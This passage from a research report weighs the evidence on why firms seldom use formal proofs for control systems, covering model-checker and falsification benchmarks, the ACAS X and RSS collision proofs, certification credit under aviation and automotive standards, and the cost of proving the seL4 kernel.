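The checker's bounded results were misleading. For six of the 17 requirements that it could translate but not settle, it did not get past the first step. For the other 11, it found no violation within a bound of roughly 90 to 260 steps, but testing showed that nine of those 11 were false. In the tank model, the violations appeared only after about 500 or 1,000 steps, because a tank takes time to fill. When the researchers made the tanks smaller and moved the sensors closer together, the checker found all 11 violations. This is a good reason to be cautious about bounded proofs, including those at Ford.

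The checker was much better on the state machine. Two of the six violations turned up in only one of the 30 test runs, so a single run would very probably have missed both. The checker found all six, in about a fifth of a second each. Its successful proofs took 0.6 seconds on average, compared with nearly six minutes for one test run. Nejati and colleagues recommend running the checker first and then testing whatever it can't settle.

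Only the aircraft and tank models included the physical system, and the aircraft was the only model the checker could not handle at all. It simulates an aeroplane moving and rotating in three dimensions, with wind and six continuous controllers. The checker could analyse it after the researchers removed the wind and replaced continuous change with small steps, but they warn that such changes can alter the model's behaviour and leave requirements about the missing parts unchecked. The tanks have simple physics, and their controller mostly decides whether to open or close valves.

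QRA, the Canadian company that makes QVTrace, employed two of the paper's authors and confirmed that the most serious obstacle to industrial adoption is that such tools may not work on some industrial models. A vendor has little reason to say this unless customers have already noticed. The other authors developed the testing method, so they had an interest in its success, but the aerospace company confirmed all the violations.

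QVTrace is not a reachability tool, and nobody has published the same comparison for CORA or KeYmaera X. The company had planted the faults, so the share of requirements that failed (40 of 92) is not evidence of how many faults a real design contains.

### Models that take hours to simulate

Testing also has a weakness, because it needs many simulations. In the study by Nejati and colleagues, one search on the aircraft model took 18.5 minutes, or about seven seconds per simulation. Some industrial models take hours per simulation. At one hour each, a search of 150 simulations would take more than six days, and the contest's limit of 1,500 would take two months.

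ARIsTEO, a tool that Menghi, Nejati and two co-authors presented in 2020, reduces the number of times the real model must be run by searching an approximation of it. It first simulates the real model, just once in the contest, and fits a simple formula that predicts the outputs from the inputs. It then searches the formula for a violation, which takes almost no computing time, and runs the real model on the input it found. If the real model also violates the requirement, the tool stops. If not, it uses the new run to improve the formula and searches again.

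In the 2026 contest, ARIsTEO violated Toyota's quick-pedal requirement after about six simulations of the real model on average, while random search failed to do so in 15,000. But it never violated the engine's high-power requirement, the transmission's speed limit or one of the requirements on the line of cars, although other tools did. ARIsTEO searches an imitation of the model and can only find faults that the imitation reproduces, so an unsuccessful search is even weaker evidence of safety than one on the full model.

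Slow models are no easier to prove safe, because the physical detail that usually slows the simulation would also overwhelm a reachability tool.

### How much the limits of the tools explain

The contests measure computing time, but most of the work for a firm comes earlier. Participants receive each problem as a short list of equations or a finished Simulink file, with a precise requirement and a stated range for every input. Someone has already clarified the requirements, which was most of the work at Ford. No report gives the hours spent simplifying the brake problem's model or writing the KeYmaera X scripts. A tool could therefore do well in the contest every year and still take too much work for a firm to use.

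Some comparisons that would matter to firms can't be made publicly. Nejati and colleagues left out Simulink Design Verifier, the checker that a firm using Simulink is most likely to have access to, because the licence from its maker, MathWorks, forbids publishing comparisons of its products with others. Confidential designs, such as Ford's code, can't be used in a contest either.

Within these limits, the results support the tool-limits explanation for some kinds of system and weaken it for others. None of the 2026 linear or nonlinear problems includes the look-up tables or variable delays that made Toyota's engine models hard to analyse. Twelve years after Toyota published its engine benchmark, the contest still uses it only as a target for falsification. The aircraft model that QVTrace could not translate posed similar difficulties. The low rating from 2016 still looks fair for systems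 like these.

It looks too low for small linear controllers such as the brake, or for collision-avoidance rules like the stopping car's. Tools can handle these, sometimes in seconds, once someone has written the model. A brake supplier that doesn't use them probably has another reason, such as the cost of modelling or doubt that a proof would find anything tests had missed.

A firm can settle that doubt without showing anyone its designs. The aerospace company in the study by Nejati and colleagues planted known faults in models typical of its work and asked vendors to find them without telling them where to look. The benchmark was also good enough to publish. A similar benchmark that included closed-loop faults and recorded the hours each vendor spent would give better evidence of the tools' value to industry than another year of running times from competitions.

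## Hybrid-systems proofs that reached products and road tests

A few proofs about moving machines, most of them about collisions between aircraft or between cars, have come closer to real use than the engine and brake examples. Their strength as evidence of demand depends on who paid for the proof, how simple the motion was, and whether the manufacturer relied on the result.

### The ACAS X proof

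ACAS X is the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) replacement for the collision-avoidance system on large airliners. It advises pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, using a huge table of scores that a computer optimised in advance. The FAA paid researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins universities to analyse it, and the US National Science Foundation supported the underlying proof methods. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) works out, for each piece of advice, the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it avoids a collision, and proves the result in KeYmaera, the forerunner of KeYmaera X. The model varies only the distance, height difference and vertical speed, and assumes perfect sensors and an intruder flying in a straight line. The researchers checked the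 table's advice at all 648.6 billion grid points. With a pilot who reacts after three seconds, 2.3% of the points, about 15 billion, had advice outside the proved region when safer advice was available. Many were false alarms, because ACAS X can correct its advice later. The team's *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016) allowed for one correction, and the count fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the pilot's assumed behaviour. ACAS X's developers turned flagged cases into stress tests and improved the system's timing estimates, although their own simulations had independently found one of the faults. Airliners now carry ACAS X. Bianco's *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* attributes its approval to years of simulation, flight testing and expert review, so the FAA apparently didn't depend on the proof.

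### Mobileye's safe distance

In 2017 Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems that Intel had bought, proposed rules for self-driving cars called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) accepted that no car can avoid every collision, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't escape if they swerve into it. They instead wanted rules that would keep a car from causing one.

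They also argued that road tests could not provide enough evidence. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a firm would have to drive it about 30 billion miles and start again whenever it changed the planning software.

The simplest RSS rule covers one car following another in a single lane. Let v be the rear car's speed and w the front car's. The rear car takes at most ρ seconds to respond, accelerates at up to A during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. The rear car must keep a distance of at least

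vρ + Aρ²/2 + (v + Aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the front car is stationary, the formula becomes the stopping car's rule, with the response time in place of the control cycle.

Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) gives sample values of ρ = 0.3 s, A = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². If both cars travel at 20 m/s, the rear car covers 6.1 m before it brakes and 53.0 m while braking. The front car stops in 25 m, so the safe distance is 34.1 m.

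The proof assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear car. The gap is then smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so checking those two moments is enough. Mobileye's researchers extended this by induction to a whole journey. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car brakes until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. They did this on paper, without a theorem prover.

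The proof no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than B. If it brakes at 10 m/s² in the example, it stops in 5 m less, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). A larger B prevents this but lengthens the required gap. With no limit on B, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as stationary and keep 59.1 m away, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They wanted regulators to choose the values.

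### How the rule entered a standard

The rule spread much further than the proof. Intel and ten car and self-driving companies published a safety framework that built on RSS, according to IT-Online. IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, then started a project on decision-making in automated vehicles. According to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*, the project used RSS as its starting point, and Intel engineer Jack Weast led it.

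The result, IEEE (2022) standard 2846, is more modest than RSS. It lists driving scenarios and, for each, the minimum set of assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model must consider. For example, a developer might have to consider how hard the car ahead could brake, but doesn't have to use Mobileye's formula. The standard leaves out perception errors, and IEEE's working group states that the standard does not guarantee the overall system's safety. In IEEE SA's *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*, Weast said regulators still had to choose the values, much as they choose speed limits.

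The industry has kept working on the standard. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announces an amendment with more scenarios and types of road user, and lists eight companies as voting members, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia. Neither Mobileye nor Intel is on that list, though either could be among the four non-voting companies, which the report doesn't name. Competing firms therefore found it worth agreeing on assumptions, but they did not commit to proving anything about their cars.

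A firm can use RSS without proving that its car obeys the rules, for example by putting the formula into software or scoring a drive by how far the car stayed above the safe distance. A library that implements some of the rules already works with simulators. RSS can also help to settle who was at fault after a crash, and Hasuo points out that unclear liability is a heavy burden for companies that want to sell automated driving. The wish to limit liability explains interest in the rules better than it explains interest in a machine-checked proof.

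### Later proofs of RSS

Hasuo, of Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), wanted to put RSS on a firmer logical basis. No computer had checked the existing mathematical proofs of its rules, and Hasuo thought human errors were likely in complicated scenarios. The car-following problem that nine automatic tools failed to solve in 2018 came from an attempt to verify such rules by computer.

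Hasuo's group developed a logic called dFHL. A statement in dFHL means that if a starting condition is true, a manoeuvre reaches its goal and a safety condition holds throughout. The original RSS rules only keep the car from colliding, which it can usually avoid by braking. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a rule for pulling over, where the car also has to reach its stopping place.

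The logic lets researchers prove a long manoeuvre in pieces. If a lane change ends in a state from which the car can safely brake to its destination, they can join the proof of the lane change to the proof of the braking. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies this approach to intersections. Each driving scenario still needs its own rule and proof, and the number of scenarios is huge.

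Even with a complete set of rules, the harder job of proving that a car follows them would remain. Hasuo explains that such a proof is difficult because the software combines numerical optimisation with machine learning. A proof about a whole car also needs a model of the car. In slides published by NII, Hasuo notes that "Modeling is costly" and that model-based development usually doesn't help, because engineers build Simulink diagrams mainly for numerical simulation. Hasuo favours proof but reaches the same conclusion as Toyota's specialists.

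Hasuo therefore recommends a "simplex architecture", in which a complex controller drives the car as long as an RSS condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a switch hands control to a simple controller that carries out the proved response, such as braking. The proof then only has to cover the switch and the simple controller. In scenarios that no rule covers, the complex controller drives without a guarantee.

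Japan's public research funder, JST, paid for this work, and some private money has followed. Hasuo is a founder of the startup Imiron. PR Times' *Imiron, Developer of Infrastructure to Ensure Safety for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reported in June that the company had raised 140 million yen, roughly a million dollars, to hire staff and develop its verification platform, SpecForge. Investors evidently see some prospect of a market, but the sum is small and doesn't show that carmakers are buying proofs.

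*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023), from Carnegie Mellon, proved the car-following rule in KeYmaera X. Its invariant is that the point where the rear car could stop is never beyond the point where the front car could. The proof covers many possible controllers. Strauss and Mitsch showed that particular controllers are among them, translated those into Python, and ran the code only in simulation.

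### Checking each plan while the car drives

RSS requires someone to work out a rule for each scenario in advance. In online verification, the car checks its plan against the traffic around it as it drives. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, argue that every traffic situation is different, so engineers would have too many to verify beforehand even after grouping similar ones.

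Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². It will have travelled 16 to 21 m after one second and 24 to 44 m after two. The verifier computes the set of positions each road user could reach and checks that the planned path stays out of all of them. These sets grow quickly, so a path planned several seconds ahead would soon have no free road left.

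The car therefore verifies a short stretch of its plan together with a fallback manoeuvre that brings it to a safe state. If the check succeeds, it drives that stretch. If the next check fails, it carries out the fallback it has already verified, so, like the stopping car, it always has a safe option.

The guarantee covers only accidents that the car would cause, so a driver who runs a red light can still hit it. The computed sets contain only lawful behaviour, and *Self-driving cars drive more safely with new algorithm*, the press release for the 2020 paper, states that the guarantee requires other road users to drive legally.

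Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, tested the method on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe paths, even when its planner ignored other road users. That is a demanding test of the safety layer, though people in a recording can't react to the car. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, had already demonstrated an earlier version in test drives with an automated car at Carnegie Mellon.

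Pek wrote in an undated paper that existing approaches were not yet ready for autonomous vehicles, partly because they were too slow for planners that replan at least 20 times a second. Each check can then take at most 50 milliseconds, far less than the general-purpose tools in the 2026 contest needed, so online methods need simpler models and specialised calculations. Pek also noted that existing approaches could not guarantee safety indefinitely for every plan and situation, and that many had no alternative plan when a check failed. The fallback manoeuvre addresses this last problem.

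The test drives and recorded scenes show that the method works on research vehicles and real traffic data, but not whether any carmaker had adopted it by 2026. A firm could be using it internally without having said so.

### Monitors derived from proofs

A proof can also be used in a run-time monitor. In 2015 the ACAS X researchers were discussing three ways to build their safe regions into the system, one of which was such a monitor. The designers could penalise unsafe advice when optimising the table, add a penalty to the scores during flight, or check the final advice and replace it if necessary, as ModelPlex does. Jeannin and colleagues thought the last option had the strongest theoretical guarantees, but it needed an extra decision component. Bianco's account of the finished system mentions no such monitor.

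The monitors that Strauss and Mitsch derived from their RSS proofs also measure how close each simulated situation comes to breaking the model's assumptions, so engineers can use them in ordinary testing to find the most dangerous runs.

A monitor derived from a proof is still a formula, and a programmer may make mistakes when turning it into code. VeriPhy, an academic tool described in WPI's *KeYmaera X Verification*, generates controller programs from verified hybrid models. Its developers also used a separately verified program to check KeYmaera X's proofs, which addresses the concern that the prover itself could be wrong.

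Researchers have also built verified monitors for robots, but not always from closed-loop proofs. *Safe-ROS* (2025) presents a safety function that watches an autonomous robot and intervenes when necessary. The proof shows that the function meets its written requirements, but not that the robot and the function together are safe. The paper describes the implementation as a proof of concept.

### What the exceptions have in common

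The collision proofs have an unusually clear requirement and model simple motion. The ACAS X model has three changing quantities, and the RSS following rule has four (the positions and speeds of two cars). Both leave out steering, and neither needs engine tables or variable delays. The modelling burden should be lightest under these conditions, so the cases support the explanation that this burden limits industry use, but they don't show that it is the main reason.

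They also avoid proving anything about the most complicated part of the system. The ACAS X team proved safe regions that didn't depend on the table, so they could reuse them when the FAA changed it. A simplex architecture or an online verifier lets a carmaker rewrite its planner without redoing the safety argument. This reduces the work of maintaining proofs, a common complaint among engineers in interviews with researchers. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the ACAS X proof to study how engineers can restate part of a model and keep its guarantee.

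Public bodies funded much of the work. Besides the FAA and JST, the US Air Force's research office funded *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), which extends the proof to intruders that manoeuvre. The main exception is RSS, which Mobileye, a private company, developed for its own industry. But a pen-and-paper proof of a simple rule costs little, and Mobileye had a commercial reason to want regulators and competitors to accept the rule.

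ACAS X also had a single owner for its specification, the FAA, which led the design and could decide what counted as a collision and how quickly a pilot should respond. Nobody had that authority over RSS. Its values depended on regulators, and the standard was written by a committee of competing companies, which agreed on assumptions and left each firm to choose its own model. A single owner probably makes a shared proof easier to commission, although two cases are too few to be sure.

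There is no evidence that a maker in any of these cases needed the proof to sell or operate its product. The industry standard for ACAS X was complete in September 2018, about three years before the proof for manoeuvring intruders appeared. The evidence that Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* cites for the helicopter version is an MIT simulation of the mid-air collision over Washington. Firms might rely on proofs they don't publish, so the record could be missing stronger cases. But ACAS X had public money, motion that was simple to model and a cooperative development team, and its developers could still win approval with simulation and flight tests.

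## What a proof counts for in certification

Safety rules influence demand for proof through certification credit, where a regulator or assessor accepts one piece of evidence in place of another required activity, such as a test. A proof may pay for itself if it lets a maker skip a thousand tests, but it is an extra cost if the maker must still run them. The amount of credit depends on the industry and on whether the proof concerns software or motion.

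### Aircraft software

Makers of airborne software work to DO-178C, a standard from December 2011. They break the system's requirements down into detailed ones, write code to meet them, and verify each step. The rigour required depends on how much harm a failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). A supplement, DO-333, sets out how proof can provide some of the evidence. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognised both documents in *AC 20-115C* (2013) and still does in its successor, *AC 20-115D* (2017). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also recognises them, in *AMC 20-115D*.

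Under DO-178C, a maker has to show that a program meets its requirements for normal inputs and copes with abnormal ones. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) explains that the maker may now use testing or proof for each of these. If the stopping car's software were airborne software, a proof that it always commands braking when the rule requires could replace the tests of that requirement at selected speeds and distances.

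For a proof to count, the method has to be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. According to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of slides on the draft, the formal model also has to be conservative, meaning that it can't leave out any real behaviour of the thing it models. The maker has to understand and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver. If the proof is about source code, the maker must also show that the property still holds in the compiled code that runs on the aircraft.

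Testers normally measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise. Low coverage can reveal missing tests, missing requirements or code that matches no requirement. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 requires four other activities instead. The maker shows that the proof of each requirement is complete, that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and that outputs depend only on the intended inputs. Someone must also look for code that matches no requirement, using review or another non-formal analysis because no practical tool can find all such code.

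The slides on the draft add that some testing is always necessary. Airbus used proof in place of some tests of individual C functions on the A380, A350 and A400M. It kept its integration tests, which check timing and hardware as well as the software's overall behaviour.

Two NASA projects explored how a maker would use the supplement. One, awarded to Boeing and the avionics firm Rockwell Collins in 2012, produced *DO-333 Case Studies*. It applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation (automatic analysis that over-approximates a program's behaviour) to a two-channel flight guidance system. The study showed what evidence each method could supply towards DO-178C's verification objectives, but it did not attempt a complete certification. Those objectives concern software, so the study does not show what credit a proof about an aircraft's motion would receive.

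The second project concerned the proof tool. A maker that wants to skip tests because a tool found a proof has to qualify the tool, which means giving the regulator evidence that it can be trusted for that purpose. Wagner and Cofer's *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (2017) examined the obstacles to qualifying existing tools. One remedy it considered was to have the tool write out its proof as a certificate for a separate program to check, so that the maker would need to qualify only the checker. VeriPhy's developers have already set up this kind of checking for KeYmaera X, so theorem provers for hybrid systems may be easier to qualify than reachability tools. NASA later paid for simulated qualifications of two more tools, described in its *DO-330 Case Studies*.

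### Proofs about an aircraft's motion

DO-178C takes the system's requirements as given, whereas a closed-loop proof addresses whether those requirements are good enough. A maker could therefore earn full credit under DO-333 for proving that code follows the cruder braking rule.

Moy and Ledinot write that errors in fielded systems tend to be in the requirements, not the code, and that formal methods can't settle, at the software level, whether engineers have captured the system's safety correctly. A hybrid-systems proof can address part of that problem because it includes the physics, but it earns no credit for this under the software standard.

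The relevant guideline is ARP4754B, which covers the development of whole aircraft systems. It includes analysis and modelling among the ways to confirm that requirements are correct, so an applicant could submit a closed-loop proof. But it has no supplement like DO-333 that lists the activities a proof replaces. The *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), from the guideline's publisher, SAE International, gives only recommendations for putting it into practice. An applicant who wanted to skip tests because of a closed-loop proof would have to negotiate that with the regulator.

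The regulator would have good reason to be cautious. A maker can argue that a model of its code leaves nothing out, because the definition of the programming language determines what the code can do. An aircraft has no such definition, and engineers learn how quickly it climbs or turns by flying it, so the proof depends on some of the flight tests that the maker would like the proof to replace.

### Cars and robots

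ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for failures in electronics and software, assigns each hazard an integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding. For each level, it grades a list of methods as highly recommended, recommended, or neither recommended nor discouraged. The table shows the 2018 edition's grades for formal verification and competing methods.

| Item to verify | Method | A | B | C | D |
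|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Formal verification | Neutral | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Safety requirements | Inspection | Recommended | Highly | Highly | Highly |
| System design | Formal verification | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| System design | Simulation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly | Highly |
| System design | Prototypes and vehicle tests | Recommended | Recommended | Highly | Highly |
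| Software architecture | Formal verification | Neutral | Neutral | Recommended | Recommended |
| Software architecture | Simulation | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly |
| Software units | Formal verification | Neutral | Neutral | Recommended | Recommended |
| Software units | Tests against requirements | Highly | Highly | Highly | Highly |

Firms choose a suitable combination of methods, prefer those with higher grades, and justify their choice. They may also use unlisted methods. A firm could therefore include a proof in its evidence, but an assessor would still expect the highly recommended tests. Closed-loop proofs apply mainly to the system design, where formal verification isn't on the list.

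ISO 26262 covers faults, but a car can also crash when nothing has broken, for example because its camera mistakes a white lorry for the sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases. Under it, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to reduce the hazardous ones. They analyse and test the known scenarios, and look for unknown ones with methods such as long road drives and randomised simulation. A hybrid-systems proof could show that a whole family of known scenarios is safe, but it can't find unknown ones because it covers only what its model includes.

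UL 4600, a 2020 standard for autonomous products, leaves the choice of methods to the developer. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, and supports each claim with evidence. A proof works well as evidence, but the developer must also argue that the assumptions of the model used in the proof hold on real roads. The standard doesn't specify which other evidence a proof would make unnecessary.

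UN Regulation 157, which is binding in the countries that apply it, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. If a slower vehicle cuts in ahead, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, when the other vehicle enters its lane, exceeds v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where v is the closing speed. Multiplying by v gives a distance, v²/12 + 0.35v, which is the stopping car's rule with braking of 6 m/s², a delay of 0.35 s and no acceleration during the delay. A car closing at 10 m/s must therefore avoid the collision if the gap is more than 11.8 m when the other vehicle enters its lane.

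This is almost an ideal requirement for a hybrid-systems proof, since it is precise, concerns motion and comes from a regulator. It uses the kind of formula that such proofs rely on, but the regulators don't ask for a proof. Manufacturers instead show compliance through track tests, road tests and an audit of their safety documents.

Robot standards follow a similar pattern. ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, lets a robot work near people if it keeps a minimum distance from them. Engineers calculate this distance by adding up how far the person could walk while the robot reacts and stops, how far the robot moves in that time, and allowances for measurement error. They measure the robot's stopping distance directly. Once a firm has applied the formula, measured the robot and tested its safety functions, little work remains that a closed-loop proof could replace.

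### Machine-learned components

The usual tests are weaker evidence for a neural network than for ordinary code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single input exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% structural coverage. Engineers also cannot trace an individual weight back to a requirement. Regulators therefore need new kinds of evidence, and proof could be one of them.

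By late 2026, regulators had not settled the question. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, applying the general framework to particular areas of aviation, would follow in 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that by September EASA had neither responded to comments on the first proposal nor published the second. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

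ARP6983 / ED-324, the joint standard from SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, is behind schedule. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only assurance levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA also plans to leave out A and B at first. The first rules will therefore not cover the functions for which a proof would matter most.

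These documents mainly call for statistical evidence. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) lists requirements, validation, robustness testing, data quality and monitoring in service as parts of AI assurance, and doesn't mention proof. The FAA wants makers to state and demonstrate properties such as a model's expected error, the confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. A proof could demonstrate the last of these by bounding how much the output can change. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods meet EASA's objectives.

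In the 2023 ForMuLA project, EASA and the avionics firm Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. They concluded that these methods can help show that a network is stable, robust and behaves as intended, but that the tools need further development to handle larger networks. These results are controller-only because they concern the network's output, not the motion of a machine.

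Collins also took a neural network through the FAA's process for novel designs. The network suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. Collins chose this function because it is at level D, and agreed with the FAA on a way to show compliance using documented training data and test results. This is a sensible first case for a regulator but a poor one for learning what a proof is worth, because a wrong suggestion would do little harm.

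### The evidence for an emergency-braking function

Automatic emergency braking monitors the road ahead and brakes the car if the driver doesn't. A supplier of such a system might already have a controller based on the stopping car's rule and be deciding whether to prove it safe in KeYmaera X. The table lists the main evidence the supplier needs and the probable effect of a proof on each item.

| Evidence | Effect of a closed-loop proof |
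|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, with an integrity level for each hazard | Unchanged |
| Review of whether the braking rule meets the safety goals | Adds strong evidence; people still review the goals |
| Simulated approaches at many speeds and distances | Removes some |
| Reviews, static analysis and tests of the code | Unchanged, unless the supplier also proves that the code follows the rule |
| Hardware-in-the-loop tests and deliberate faults | Unchanged |
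| Failure rates of the electronics | Unchanged |
| Performance of the camera and radar in rain, glare and clutter | Unchanged |
| Track tests for approval under UN Regulation 152 | Unchanged |
| Measured braking on wet roads and with worn pads | Adds measurements, because the proof needs a lower limit |
| Plant model, with a justification for each assumption | Adds |
| Evidence that the proof tool is trustworthy | Adds |

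The proof removes only part of one item of certification work, simulation, which takes little computer time. Suppose the supplier simulates 25 speeds, 20 distances and five positions within the control cycle. At ten seconds each, those 2,500 runs would take one computer about seven hours. The proof also covers the values in between, but an assessor working from ISO 26262 would still expect to see simulations.

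The function must also avoid braking unnecessarily, because that can cause a crash from behind. To guarantee that a car at 20 m/s never hits the obstacle, even with braking of only 3 m/s², the controller would have to brake 66.7 m away. On a dry road with braking of 5 m/s², 40 m is enough, so the car would brake 27 m, or 1.3 seconds, too early. Drivers would see this as a false alarm. Real systems intervene late, and Regulation 152 allows some impact speed at the higher test speeds. "Never hits the obstacle" is therefore the wrong property to prove for this product. The supplier could instead prove limits on the impact speed and on how early the car brakes, but it would have to work out both limits first.

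A proof would be worth more in a system that changes often, such as an automated car with a simplex architecture, in which a complex planner hands over to a proved fallback controller. If an assessor accepted the proof as a reason not to repeat most scenario tests after each planner update, the developer would save on testing with every release. The standards for cars don't rule this out, but they don't guarantee it either.

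### Testing the weak-credit explanation

If proof is rare because it earns little certification credit, it should be common where it earns a lot. Railways seem to fit this pattern. The 2001 first edition of EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, recommended formal proof at the lower integrity levels and highly recommended it at the top two, a grade that ISO 26262 never gives formal verification. Suppliers of train control systems have used proof on several driverless metro lines.

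Weak certification credit for closed-loop proofs may be a result of low use as well as a cause of it, because in both rail and aviation, companies began using formal proof before the standards that covered it were written. Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in 1998 with formally proved safety software, three years before the railway standard. Airbus began moving formal verification from research into its development teams in 2001, and Dassault-Aviation began experimenting with it on flight control software in 2004. The aviation standard at the time, DO-178B, did not fully recognise proof as a replacement for testing, so Airbus persuaded the authorities to accept it as an alternative method. Delseny of Airbus and Ledinot of Dassault then took part in the standards work that led to DO-178C and its supplement, which set down methods that some committee members could already use.

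In aviation, proof of software has earned certification credit since 2011, but there is little sign that it has become routine. The best-documented users, Airbus and Dassault, started before then. Automated model analysis was rare in the 2019 survey by Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues, which drew heavily on space and aviation, but that survey covered autonomous systems, not airborne software in general. Some use has probably gone unreported. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, an account from Rockwell Collins, points out that industry has less need than researchers to publicise such work.

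The credit for proof in DO-333 is weaker than it looks, which gives the weak-credit explanation some support. A maker that wants to skip tests must qualify the tool, justify the assumptions and find unreachable code by hand, and it still has to run integration tests. Wagner and Cofer's study of obstacles to qualification supports this point. But firms with a suitable use for proof can evidently meet such conditions. Airbus met similar ones before DO-333 existed, and found that proof took less effort overall than testing individual functions.

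Weak certification credit is therefore probably a secondary cause for software proofs. It matters more for closed-loop proofs, because no standard lists a test that they replace. A maker has to justify the whole cost of a closed-loop proof by the faults it finds or the design work it saves, and the supplier in the braking example would struggle to do that.

Nobody has directly tested whether carmakers would use proofs more if they earned better certification credit. A regulator could test this by accepting a proof of the switch and fallback controller in place of most repeated scenario tests after an update. If carmakers still didn't use proofs, the reason would be something other than credit, most likely the cost of the model and the proof.

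## What formal proof costs, and where firms found it worth paying for

Many engineers doubt that formal proof is worth its cost, but few firms have published what a proof cost them. The most detailed accounts come from software research, where some teams recorded their hours. Those figures can be used to estimate how much a proof about a machine would have to save a firm to be worth paying for.

### Twenty person-years for one kernel

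The best-documented case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and passes messages between programs. From 2005 to 2009, a research team in Australia used the theorem prover Isabelle to show that the kernel's C code, about 8,700 lines, does what its specification requires. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20.

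Nine of those 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could use, and 11 into seL4 itself. The team expected a second kernel of this kind to need about six person-years of proof and two of development. The total of eight person-years is twice what a standard cost model predicts for the same code without a proof.

Whether formal proof is expensive depends on the alternative. The kernel and its proof cost $362 a line, and the team estimated $127 a line for a second kernel. It compared these figures with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for software at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, a scheme for evaluating security products. (The team's first paper, Klein (2009), misprinted this as $10,000.) A firm that already needed that level of assurance would save money by proving its code, but a firm satisfied with ordinary testing would pay about twice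 as much to prove its code. In 2009 a contributor to the Secure Coding mailing list put the effort at about 30 staff-years for 7,500 lines and doubted that most real-world firms would find it cost-effective.

Student projects and work on a version for another processor exposed 16 faults in the C code, and the proof then exposed 144. Most of the 144 were simple slips such as typos, though many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. Student projects aren't systematic testing, so the comparison doesn't show how many faults a car supplier's tests would have missed.

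As in hybrid-systems proofs, the invariants were much of the difficulty. They took 80% of the effort in the first, larger stage of the proof.

### The cost of changing a proved design

Klein and colleagues also put figures on proof upkeep, for several changes to seL4.

| Change to seL4 | Time to design and write | Time to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
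| New system call that combines existing ones | 1 day | Under a quarter of a person-month |
| Redesigned scheduler | Not given | 9 person-months |
| New way of replying to messages (under 5% of the code) | Not given | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

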